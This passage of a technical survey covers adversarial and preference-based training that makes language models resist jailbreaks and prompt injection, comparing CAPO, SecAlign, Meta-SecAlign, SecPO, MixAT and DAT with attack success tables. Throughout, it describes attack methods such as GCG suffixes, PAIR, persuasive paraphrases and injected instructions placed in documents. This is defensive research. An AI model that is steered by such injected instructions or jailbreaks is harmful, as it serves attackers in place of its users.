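where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The margin measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. The DPO loss is

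$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favours a larger margin. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that DPO may end up with too little regularisation and settle on a single answer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes this to the implied reward, which has no upper limit and can therefore outweigh the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

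Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the endless push with a target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target margin is 2. The loss is zero when the ratio between the two answers' probabilities is e² (about 7.4) times its value in the reference model. A smaller β sets a larger target and lets the model move further from the reference.

### The toward and away losses as a preference pair

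Take the refusal y_s as the preferred answer and the harmful answer y_h as the rejected one. With equal weights and the plain logarithm that CAT uses, the toward and away losses on an attacked request x̂ add up to

$$-\log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x}) + \log P_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x})$$

This is the trained model's part of the margin with its sign reversed. The reference model's part is a constant, because its weights never change. For a single example, all three losses therefore change the weights along the same line, which makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. They differ in how hard they push:

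| Margin h | Plain toward and away losses | DPO, β = 0.25 | IPO, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1 | 0.24 | 28 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | −16 |

The columns have different scales, so only the change down each column matters. The plain losses apply a constant push, which is why CAT needs its cut-offs. DPO's push weakens gradually. IPO's push is strongest on the examples furthest from the target, falls to zero at the target and reverses if the model overshoots.

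When Rafailov and colleagues removed the easing-off from DPO, so that the push on every pair stayed constant, the language model could degenerate. CAT's early models degenerated in a similar way when the away loss dominated.

### Attacking the trained model and not the reference

In CAPO, the trained model sees the attacked request and the reference model sees the original one. The margin becomes

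$$h = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}$$

and training minimises the IPO loss (h − 1/(2β))². The attack on the embeddings is the same as in CAT. (Xhonneux and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the loss. It would suit the log σ of DPO, but with a square it would drive the margin away from its target.)

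In a hypothetical example, β is 0.25 and the reference model, given the plain request, assigns a log-probability of −5 to the refusal and −20 to the harmful answer, a difference of 15 in favour of the refusal.

| Situation | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, no attack | −5 | −20 | 0 | 4 |
| Start of training, under attack | −9 | −12 | −12 | 196 |
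| After successful training, under attack | −4.5 | −21.5 | 2 | 0 |

The attack cuts the refusal's lead from 15 to 3, which is 12 less than the reference model's lead on the plain request. Subtracting the target of 2 from −12 gives −14, so the loss is 196. Training has to raise the lead to 17 while the attack continues. Without an attack, the loss would start at only 4, so most of what the model has to learn is how to counter the attack.

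If the reference model also saw the attack, its lead would be 3 and the target only 5. The trained model could then reach zero loss while remaining much easier to push towards the harmful answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO targets a fixed improvement over the reference model, whatever the reference model's own preference. A stronger attack would therefore make the problem worse. If it made the reference model favour the harmful answer by 6, the trained model would still favour that answer by 4 at zero loss, making it about 55 times as probable as the refusal.

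Xhonneux and colleagues settled on a clean reference after finding that attacking the reference made training unstable in the DPO version. They tentatively suggest that the clean reference gives roughly the right log-probabilities for the safe answer. They compare this with advice from Rafailov and colleagues, who recommend fitting the reference model to the preferred answers if no supervised fine-tuned model is available. An attacked reference would also give different values after every new attack, so the training target would keep changing. The paper does not test which of these causes the instability.

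### How the reference can replace ordinary data

CAPO trains only on harmful requests, with no ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness. The target margin provides some of the protection that CAT gets from its retain loss. If training pushed the refusal to −0.1 and the harmful answer to −60 in the example above, the margin would be 44.9 and the loss about 1,840. The loss therefore doesn't reward ever more certain refusals, and once most pairs are near the target, further training changes the weights little.

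Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on drift from the original model. The protection is only indirect, since the loss includes no harmless requests and nothing in it stops the model from refusing them if that helps with the harmful ones. The loss also fixes only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Values of −30 and −47 would satisfy it as well as −4.5 and −21.5, although the first pair would make the model very unlikely to give that particular refusal. Experiments are needed to show whether the pull towards the reference model is enough.

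### Results on Phi-3 and Gemma

Xhonneux and colleagues trained CAPO on two small models, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2B. The attack columns show success rates on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last attack puts 64 examples of compliance in the prompt.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Examples of compliance | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% | 69.4% |
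| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% | 67.3% |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% | 38.9% |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 38.3% |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

On Phi-3, CAPO stopped every PAIR attack, while CAT made no difference. The paper's claim of 100% robustness for this model holds for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR but not for the examples of compliance. On Gemma, CAPO did worse than CAT against GCG and about as well against the other attacks.

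Neither model lost much knowledge, but both became worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, which rates replies out of ten, CAPO lowered Phi-3's score from 8.14 to 7.53 and Gemma's from 5.76 to 4.58. Scores after CAT were similar. Phi-3 refused fewer harmless requests phrased like harmful ones after CAPO (4 of 40) than after CAT (14 of 40).

When the harmful requests were rephrased politely, the success rate fell from 25% to 0% on Phi-3 with CAPO but rose from 5% to 10% on Gemma. The increase on Gemma is only two requests, and Xhonneux and colleagues found cases where the automatic judge had marked harmful answers as safe.

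These results support the claim that CAPO can preserve roughly as much usefulness as CAT without any ordinary conversations in the training data. They can't show that the preference loss is better than separate toward and away losses, because the training also differed in other ways. By the paper's count of passes, CAPO trained on about 23,000 attacked examples and CAT on about 6,200, and the tables of settings list different limits on attack size. More exposure to attacks could explain part of Phi-3's improvement against PAIR.

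### Removing the attack and changing its strength

Preference training on refusals and harmful answers did little without an attack during training. With CAPO's loss alone, GCG succeeded on one fewer request on Gemma and one more on Phi-3. Negative preference optimisation, which trains only against the unwanted answer, also made almost no difference without an attack.

Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, found that toward and away losses alone stopped most GCG attacks on Llama 3. The IPO target may explain the difference. A model that already refuses plain requests needs only a small further change to reach the target, whereas toward and away losses can keep changing the model. This explanation is a guess, because the models and training data also differed.

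Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different values of the two main settings, β and ε (the largest permitted shift of an embedding). They measured robustness by the lowest loss GCG could reach on a harmful answer, so a higher loss means a more robust model. As β rose to 0.5, this loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, while accuracy on MMLU rose from about 25% to 38%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a very small β, and therefore a very large target margin, had evidently ruined the model.

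According to the main text, allowing larger attacks in training by raising ε also makes the model more robust but less useful. The appendix reports the opposite. As ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1, the GCG loss falls from 14.9 to almost zero and accuracy rises from 0% to about 39%. The appendix probably has the ε values reversed, because training against a stronger attack should not leave the model with no resistance. In either case, the most robust version could no longer answer any of the questions correctly.

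The best value of β is also uncertain. The table of settings gives 0.25 for both models, but the text gives 0.5 for Phi-3, which would halve its target margin from 2 to 1.

### Adversary-aware DPO for models that see images

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so a gradient attack can work directly on the pixels. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of attack with DPO on two versions of LLaVA, an open 7-billion-parameter model.

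They first adversarially train a reference model with a toward loss on attacked pictures and a retain loss on ordinary requests. Then they run DPO against this reference, searching for a new attack on the model being trained in each iteration. As in CAPO, the reference model sees the original picture. They also tested each part of the method separately. For LLaVA-1.5, they report results on an attack that optimises a new picture for every request, a set of text jailbreaks paired with pictures, and MM-Vet, a test of general usefulness.

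| Training | Picture attack | Text jailbreaks | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 42.0% | 29.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0% | 9.6% | 28.9 |
| DPO with attacks | 8.5% | 9.1% | 28.9 |
| DPO with hardened reference | 1.0% | 2.4% | 23.3 |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.2% | 24.2 |

DPO with attacks is the closest equivalent to CAPO. It greatly improved resistance to the picture attack without lowering the MM-Vet score more than ordinary DPO did, but it hardly helped against text jailbreaks, which don't change the pixels. Hardening the reference model helped against both but made the model noticeably less useful.

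It isn't clear how the hardened reference helped. DPO usually starts from its reference model, so the trained model may have inherited its robustness from the first stage. Weng and colleagues don't report results for the hardened reference alone, which would settle the question. For LLaVA-1.5, they also used a β of 0.01 with the hardened reference and 0.1 without it, and trained for half as many epochs. On LLaVA-1.6, the hardened reference without further attacks did slightly worse against the picture attack than ordinary DPO (8.5% compared with 7.0%), while the full method stopped it completely.

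When a latent attack replaced the picture attack during DPO, the picture attack succeeded on 31.5% of requests at test time, almost as often as after ordinary DPO, and success on another set of picture-and-text jailbreaks rose from 8.8% to 23.1%. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to particular patterns in its hidden layers. Training against the picture attack worked better here, perhaps because it altered pixels, as the attacker did.

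### Preference pairs from an attacking model

Preference pairs can also contain attacks written in ordinary text. In *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024), one language model writes attacks on another, and both learn from the results through DPO. The target was the base version of Llama 3 8B, after fine-tuning on general conversations with as much unsafe material removed as possible. Each of three rounds works as follows:

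1. Give the attacking model 5,000 sets of example prompts and have it write five new attacks for each.
2. Collect five answers from the target to every attack, for 125,000 answers in all, and have a safety classifier label them.
3. Train the attacker to prefer attacks that succeeded over attacks that failed.
4. Train the target to prefer its own safe answers over its own unsafe answers to the same attack.

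The target thus learns from two answers it could have given itself, with no fixed refusal. Its reference model is the target from the previous round, which is given the same attack. CAPO avoids this arrangement, but it is less of a problem for SEAS because the reference becomes safer with each round.

On a fixed set of test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, 10.9% and 7.0% over three rounds of training. When Diao and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the safe answers alone, the rate was 67.9% after the first round and 32.9% after the second, so the rejected answers made a large difference. Training once on the data from all three rounds gave 26.8%, so repeating the cycle also helped. Much of the early gain could still come from ordinary safety fine-tuning, since the target model had received almost none.

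SEAS made the target model resistant to older attacks but also produced an attacker that could still break it. Attacks from the original attacking model succeeded only 3.1% of the time against the final target, while attacks from the final attacking model succeeded 74.0% of the time. In effect, each update to the target used attacks on its previous version, and three updates were too few to make it resist the newest attacker.

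### SecAlign and prompt injection

Preference pairs suit prompt injection particularly well because the correct answer is easy to specify. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains a different instruction, the model should write the summary. It doesn't need to refuse, so training on the preferred answer also teaches it to be helpful.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs automatically. It takes an ordinary task that comes with some text to work on, and inserts an instruction from another, randomly chosen task into that text. The preferred answer responds to the user's task and the rejected answer responds to the inserted one. In 10% of examples, the inserted text also imitates the end of the model's answer and the beginning of a new request. The method needs no human labelling because the dataset already contains good answers to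 both tasks.

StruQ, an earlier defence than SecAlign, trained on similar inputs but only on the preferred answers. In one comparison, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −140 and SecAlign to about −300. The strongest optimised injections succeeded in 97% of tests against undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The only injected task in these tests was to print a fixed word, so they provide little evidence about subtler goals.

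The attack success rate also depended on the preference loss. On the original Llama 7B, GCG succeeded 15% of the time after DPO, 34% after ORPO (supervised fine-tuning with a slight penalty on rejected answers) and 9% after KTO. KTO, which scores answers using a model of how people value gains and losses, took 40 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for DPO.

SecAlign is data augmentation with a preference loss, although the paper presents it as a form of adversarial training. It generates every injected prompt before training, by joining pieces of text, so the attacks do not adapt to the model. Running GCG inside the training loop would have taken an estimated thousands of GPU-hours.

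### Meta-SecAlign and the shortcut in the data

SecAlign's automatically generated training data almost always put the inserted instruction at the end of the input, so the model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. This is a serious flaw in a system with standing instructions from a developer, where the last instruction is often the user's actual request. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign cut the success rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks, from 59.8% to 6.2%.

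Meta-SecAlign places about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning of the text instead. It also has the original model write both answers in each pair, so that training doesn't have to teach it another model's style. The preferred answer comes from the task without the injection and the rejected one from the injected task by itself. On AgentDojo, both changes were necessary:

| Source of the answers | Position of injection | Tasks completed | Attack success |
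|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself | End only | 15.5% | 0% |
| Older OpenAI model | Start or end | 15.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Start or end | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Model itself | Start or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Training on better answers from GPT-5 made the model less useful and less secure than training on its own answers did. A model can also look secure because it completes few tasks, as the first two rows show. The final score of 84.5% is well above the undefended model's 59.8%, but this gain is specific to Llama 3.3, which often failed to call its tools properly before training. On four other models tested, usefulness stayed close to its original level or fell slightly.

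Meta-SecAlign's inserted instructions are still fixed in advance. GCG injections succeeded in 47.1% of tests against its 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.8% against SecAlign. Newer search-based attacks succeed far more often.

### Adding a search to the preference pairs

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, changed both the loss and the attacks. Their argument for the loss explains CAPO's clean reference more formally. An ideal model would behave the same way with an injection as without it, and without one it would behave just like the original model. Putting these two conditions together gives

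$$P_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The ideal model doesn't exist, but the right-hand side is available during training. SecPO therefore uses the DPO loss, giving the injected input to the trained model and the clean input to the reference model. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign give both models the injected input, which keeps the trained model close to the original model's insecure behaviour.

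The change has its largest effect late in training. With the numbers from the CAPO example, SecPO's push is about 1.9 times as strong as DPO's at the start. Once the preferred answer has recovered its original lead of 15, DPO's push is weak because the example counts as nearly solved under its loss, while SecPO's is still more than ten times as strong. The argument applies to jailbreaks only if the original model refuses the plain harmful request. If it complies, a clean reference also favours the harmful answer.

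SecPO runs PAIR against the current model in every batch to find stronger attacks. A second language model proposes eight versions of each injection, a judge scores the results, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the best injection found. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 H200s, or 288 GPU-hours. Running the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks was an additional cost.

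The methods differ in when they look for attacks and in what the reference model sees:

| Method | Search for attacks | Reference model's input |
|---|---|---|
| CAPO | At every update | Clean |
| Adversary-aware DPO | At every iteration | Clean |
| SEAS | Before each of three rounds | Attacked |
| SecAlign | None | Attacked |
| Meta-SecAlign | None | Attacked |
| SecPO | In every batch | Clean |

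Searching made little difference against fixed attacks but a large difference against attackers that adapt. On SEP, a benchmark of injected instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign and 1.4% with SecPO. When a genetic search could make 800 attempts per test, the rates were 89.1% and 12.3%. With an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, they were 95.1% and 7.0%. Average scores on six tests of usefulness stayed within a point of the undefended model's.

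Adding the search to DPO lowered the success rates of three adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and switching to the new loss lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The test injections came from search methods that were not used in training, although TAP is closely related to PAIR.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also used the stored injections found against Llama to train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, which took 56 GPU-hours and no new search. The genetic attack then succeeded on 13.3% of SEP tests, compared with 93.7% for Meta-SecAlign. On 80 AgentDojo tests, the rates were 8.8% and 78.8%, even though the training data contained no tool use. *MIXAT* had found that stored attacks gave much weaker protection than fresh ones. The Qwen experiment didn't compare stored attacks with a fresh search on the same model, so it doesn't contradict this finding, but it shows that stored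 attacks can still give substantial protection when a full search would take too much compute.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also tried attacking the embeddings, as CAPO does, which takes less compute, but did not find it effective against prompt injection. This may be because small shifts to the embeddings are unlikely to produce changes in meaning like the one in a published example from their search, where the injection presents the attacker's task as a required final check on the user's task.

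## Covering the range of harmful prompts

CAT searches only close to its training prompts, so two later methods start its attack from different prompts. MixAT uses paraphrases, and distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses prompts that another language model writes to fit a harmful answer. In their developers' tests, both had much lower worst-case attack success rates than CAT, but most of DAT's advantage comes from a single attack that closely resembles its training data.

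### Search error and coverage error

Hu and colleagues trace the failures of adversarial training to a search that misses the worst change to a training prompt and a dataset that lacks prompts people would write. Their R_pop and R_emp (the worst-case losses averaged over all plausible harmful requests and over the training prompts) make it possible to separate the two errors. If R_found is the average loss under the attacks that training actually finds, then

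$$R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{found}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search error}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the loss is 0.2 under the attacks found, a perfect search around the same prompts would raise it to 0.5, and the worst-case loss over everything people might write is 2.0. Search error then accounts for 0.3 of the 1.8 gap and coverage error for 1.5, so even a perfect search would leave most of it.

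Whether a jailbreak is due to coverage error or search error depends on the perturbation set. A jailbreak that puts the request in the past tense is due to coverage error if the simulated attacker may only shift embeddings slightly, but to search error if the attacker may rewrite the request freely.

Coverage error also affects image classifiers. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, although it classified about 87% of new pictures correctly without an attack. The search for attacks had evidently worked on the training pictures, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small.

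They also proved that robustness can require more data in a very simple case. Two classes of points in d dimensions scatter around opposite centres, and one labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples n that a learner needs is roughly

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

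where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit holds for every possible learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that small fixed datasets are enough for language. It is only suggestive, because the proof concerns small numerical shifts and not rewording. Schmidt and colleagues also found that with nearly binary data, a classifier that first rounds each value can become robust without the extra examples.

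Making better use of the existing prompts doesn't remove coverage error. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduce WARDEN, which keeps the attack from CAT, CAPO or MixAT but gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Apart from a term that doesn't involve the model, it minimises

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

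where L_i is the adversarial loss on example i, and training adjusts τ as it goes. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last gets 25% of the weight in an ordinary average, 33% when τ is 10 and 95% when τ is 1. On Mistral 7B, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks on a CAPO-trained model from 44.1% to 20.6%. But the weight can only go to prompts that are already in the dataset, and Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

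Better coverage can help even without an attack search during training. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) fine-tuned six copies of Gemma 2B to refuse harmful prompts, each on 1,024 prompts from a different automatic method. The copy trained on prompts from a method that deliberately seeks variety was the most robust to the other methods' prompts, and none of the other copies could resist that method's prompts.

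### MixAT and its controls

*MIXAT*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses PAP to reword each harmful request with one of 40 persuasive strategies. It then applies CAT's attack to the embeddings of the reworded request. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x, the perturbation set is

$$T_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

On average, half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the original requests. In both cases, the attack takes ten gradient steps and training uses the toward, away and retain losses.

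Two other training methods help show what each part of MixAT contributes. Paraphrase-only training leaves out the embedding attack. DualAT uses both paraphrases and embedding attacks but never applies the attack to a paraphrase, so each batch contains either unmodified paraphrases or original requests with shifted embeddings. For a request with three paraphrases, DualAT covers a small region around the request and three isolated points, while MixAT covers a small region around each of the four.

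These are the attack success rates for Llama3-8B on 40 harmful requests:

| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 30% | 47.5% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| DualAT | 10% | 7.5% | 25% | 20% | 37.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0% | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15% |

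The worst case also includes direct requests, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks.

CAT stopped most GCG suffixes but did nothing against TAP or PAIR, which rewrite the request. Training only on paraphrases greatly reduced the success of TAP and PAIR but gave no protection against GCG. This fits the distinction between the two errors, since paraphrase training covers more kinds of prompts but doesn't search around them, while CAT searches only around plain requests. Either method alone leaves a high worst-case attack success rate because an attacker can choose the attack that the training missed.

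DualAT combines the two kinds of protection, and MixAT improves on it mainly against PAIR. The two methods did about equally well against GCG. Placing the embedding attack around paraphrases therefore seems to help more against further rewording than against optimised suffixes. Results on PAP aren't independent evidence of this because MixAT was trained on PAP, but it wasn't trained on TAP or PAIR.

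Llama3-8B trained with MixAT remained vulnerable almost only to GCG. Starting 10% of the training attacks from GCG suffixes lowered GCG's success rate from 22.5% to 2.5%, but training took several times as much compute.

### How firm the MixAT comparison is

The test has only 40 requests, so DualAT's 37.5% and MixAT's 25% differ by five requests. The 95% confidence interval for a measured rate of 25% runs from about 14% to 40%. The attacks also add randomness. Three runs against one CAT-trained Zephyr model gave worst-case rates of 70%, 40% and 55%.

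A larger experiment on Zephyr gives better evidence that MixAT beats DualAT. *MIXAT* reports results for both methods with paraphrases making up 10% to 90% of the training attacks, in steps of 10%. MixAT had the lower worst-case rate at eight of the nine settings, and its average across all nine was 14%, compared with 38% for DualAT. Even with 10% paraphrases, MixAT's rate was 22.5%, compared with 75% for a CAT run of the same length, so a little variety in the starting prompts evidently lowers the rate substantially. The best share of paraphrases is much less clear, since the rates rise and fall without a pattern as the share increases from 30% to 100%.

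The 40-request set may also make MixAT look more robust than it is. On Zephyr, five attacks (direct requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN) all failed against MixAT on the 40 requests, but their combined worst-case success rate was 6.7% on a set of 240. Against CAT, the same attacks had a combined worst-case rate of 70% on the smaller set and 56.2% on the larger one, so MixAT was still much more robust.

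Other models show similar differences, with one partial exception:

| Model | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 100% | 52.5% |

After MixAT training, attacks on Mistral still succeeded 40% of the time with GCG, 25% with PAIR and 22.5% with TAP. MixAT did much better than CAT, but these rates are too high to call the model safe.

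### Writing prompts to fit a harmful answer

MixAT's coverage depends on a list of persuasive strategies that people devised. Hu and colleagues, who introduced DAT in February 2026, wanted a source of prompts that doesn't depend on such a list, so they work back from a harmful answer to prompts that might have produced it.

An ordinary language model gives the probability of an answer y after a prompt x. Finding suitable prompts requires the reverse, the probability of a prompt given the answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, instead of always writing from left to right. It can therefore hold an answer fixed and fill in the prompt before it, a technique called inpainting. DAT uses it as follows:

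1. Take a harmful behaviour from HarmBench's training set, together with a compliant answer.
2. Use LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to write 1,000 prompts that fit the answer.
3. Send the prompts to the model that needs protection, have a judge score the replies, and keep the 16 prompts that drew the most harmful ones.
4. Run CAT's embedding attack from each of these prompts, then train with the away and toward losses and a KL penalty that preserves ordinary behaviour.

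The main experiments used 1,600 generated prompts. Diffusion prompts were less similar to one another than prompts from GCG or Best-of-N. Diffusion attacks written for Llama3-8B also transferred to five other models more often than attacks from those two methods.

Hu and colleagues distinguish data-specific prompts from model-specific ones. A data-specific prompt would naturally precede a harmful answer in human language, so it should work on many models. A model-specific prompt, such as a typical GCG suffix, exploits the quirks of one model. DAT uses diffusion sampling to find the data-specific prompts and the embedding attack to deal with the model-specific ones.

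The embedding attack in this version has no practical limit on the size of its shifts. If the search were perfect, the starting prompt would make no difference, because unlimited shifts can turn a prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt of the same length. The starting prompt matters because the search is short, with 20 steps for Llama and 40 for Qwen. DAT's sampled prompts could therefore help partly by giving this short search better starting points, as well as by covering more of the language.

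### What the fidelity bound assumes

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between R_pop, restricted here to prompts with harmful answers, and R_diff, the same worst-case loss averaged over prompts from the diffusion model. Suppose that the loss always lies between −M and M, and that the diffusion model's prompts are close to real ones in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot \mid y),\, p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot \mid y)\big)\Big] \le \eta$$

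Here q(· | y) is the true distribution of prompts that precede a harmful answer y, and p_diff(· | y) is the diffusion model's version. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities over all prompts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The theorem then gives

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\eta$$

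The proof starts with a single answer y, for which the difference between the two average losses is the sum over prompts of the loss times the difference in probability. The absolute value of the loss is at most M, so the size of this sum is at most M times the total absolute difference in probability, or 2M times the distance. Averaging over y gives the bound. If M were 10 and η were 0.05 (invented values), the average loss on real prompts would be at most 1 higher than on the diffusion model's prompts.

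In practice the bound is much less reassuring than in this example. Nobody has measured η for LLaDA, and it could be close to 1. Total variation compares exact strings, so two distributions can be far apart even if they contain the same requests worded slightly differently. When η is 1, the bound is 2M, which is the largest possible difference anyway. The assumption about M also fits the experiments poorly. Log-probabilities can fall without limit unless the developer clips the loss, and Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs because this improved robustness.

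DAT's training also departs from the theorem in its prompts and answers. DAT keeps the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts, so the model no longer trains on the diffusion model's own distribution, which is what the bound describes. The theorem also averages over all harmful answers, weighted by how often they occur, while DAT uses a prepared answer for each behaviour in the training set. Chen, Wang and colleagues include DAT in their criticism that targeted methods cover too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. DAT varies the prompts a great deal but doesn't vary the answers in the same way.

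### Results on Llama and Qwen

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. The training requests came from a different benchmark. The direct attack sent each request unchanged and collected 1,000 answers. Best-of-N tried 1,000 random variations of each request, and the inpainting attack used 1,024 diffusion prompts. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts worked.

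| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B, sampled prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
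| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

DAT's worst-case rate was less than half that of any other method on Llama and less than a quarter on Qwen. On Llama, the DAT and CAT models complied with the same share of harmless test requests, so a greater general tendency to refuse doesn't explain DAT's advantage over CAT there.

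When trained on sampled prompts alone, without the embedding attack, the model resisted inpainting slightly better than DAT did but had almost no defence against Best-of-N, which scrambles words and changes capital letters. CAT stopped Best-of-N completely but not inpainting. As with MixAT, the model needed both varied prompts and a search around them, and training on either alone gave the same worst-case rate of 88%.

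Hu and colleagues then varied the number of sampled prompts per behaviour. Raising it from 1 to 16 lowered inpainting's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%. The main results give 32% for DAT against the same attack, which suggests that the settings differed. They present this drop as evidence for the theorem, but the theorem has no term for the number of samples. The drop does support the more general idea that training on few prompts leads to coverage error.

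Another test compared a model trained on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts with one trained on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance with harmless requests, the first model resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours and the second on 39%. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted on 46%, so the choice of prompts mattered more than their number.

Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to produce harmful answers. Their experiment can't quite show this, because they ranked the prompts by how likely the target model was to give the harmful answer, which measures what works on one model, not what people would write. The result fits equally well with the usual argument for adversarial training, that a model learns most from prompts it currently fails on.

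### Whether the test favours DAT

DAT trains on inpainting prompts, and its advantage over competing methods comes from the inpainting attack. For CAT and MixAT, inpainting accounts for all or nearly all of the worst-case rate in the table. The comparison might therefore show only that a model resists the attack it was trained on, as R2D2 resists GCG.

The other four attacks allow a rough check. Hu and colleagues don't give a worst-case rate without inpainting, but it can't be lower than the rate of the most successful remaining attack or higher than the sum of all four:

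| Training | Llama3-8B, without inpainting | Qwen2.5-14B, without inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4–10% | 5–7% |
| DAT | 8–18% | 5–8% |

On these attacks, DAT has no visible advantage over MixAT with GCG, and on Llama it may be slightly worse. It does clearly better than CAT on Qwen, where PAIR's success rate was 14% against CAT and 0% against DAT. But DAT's embedding attack took twice as many steps as CAT's there, so the sampled prompts may not account for all of the improvement. On Llama, DAT did somewhat better than CAT against PAIR and somewhat worse against GCG.

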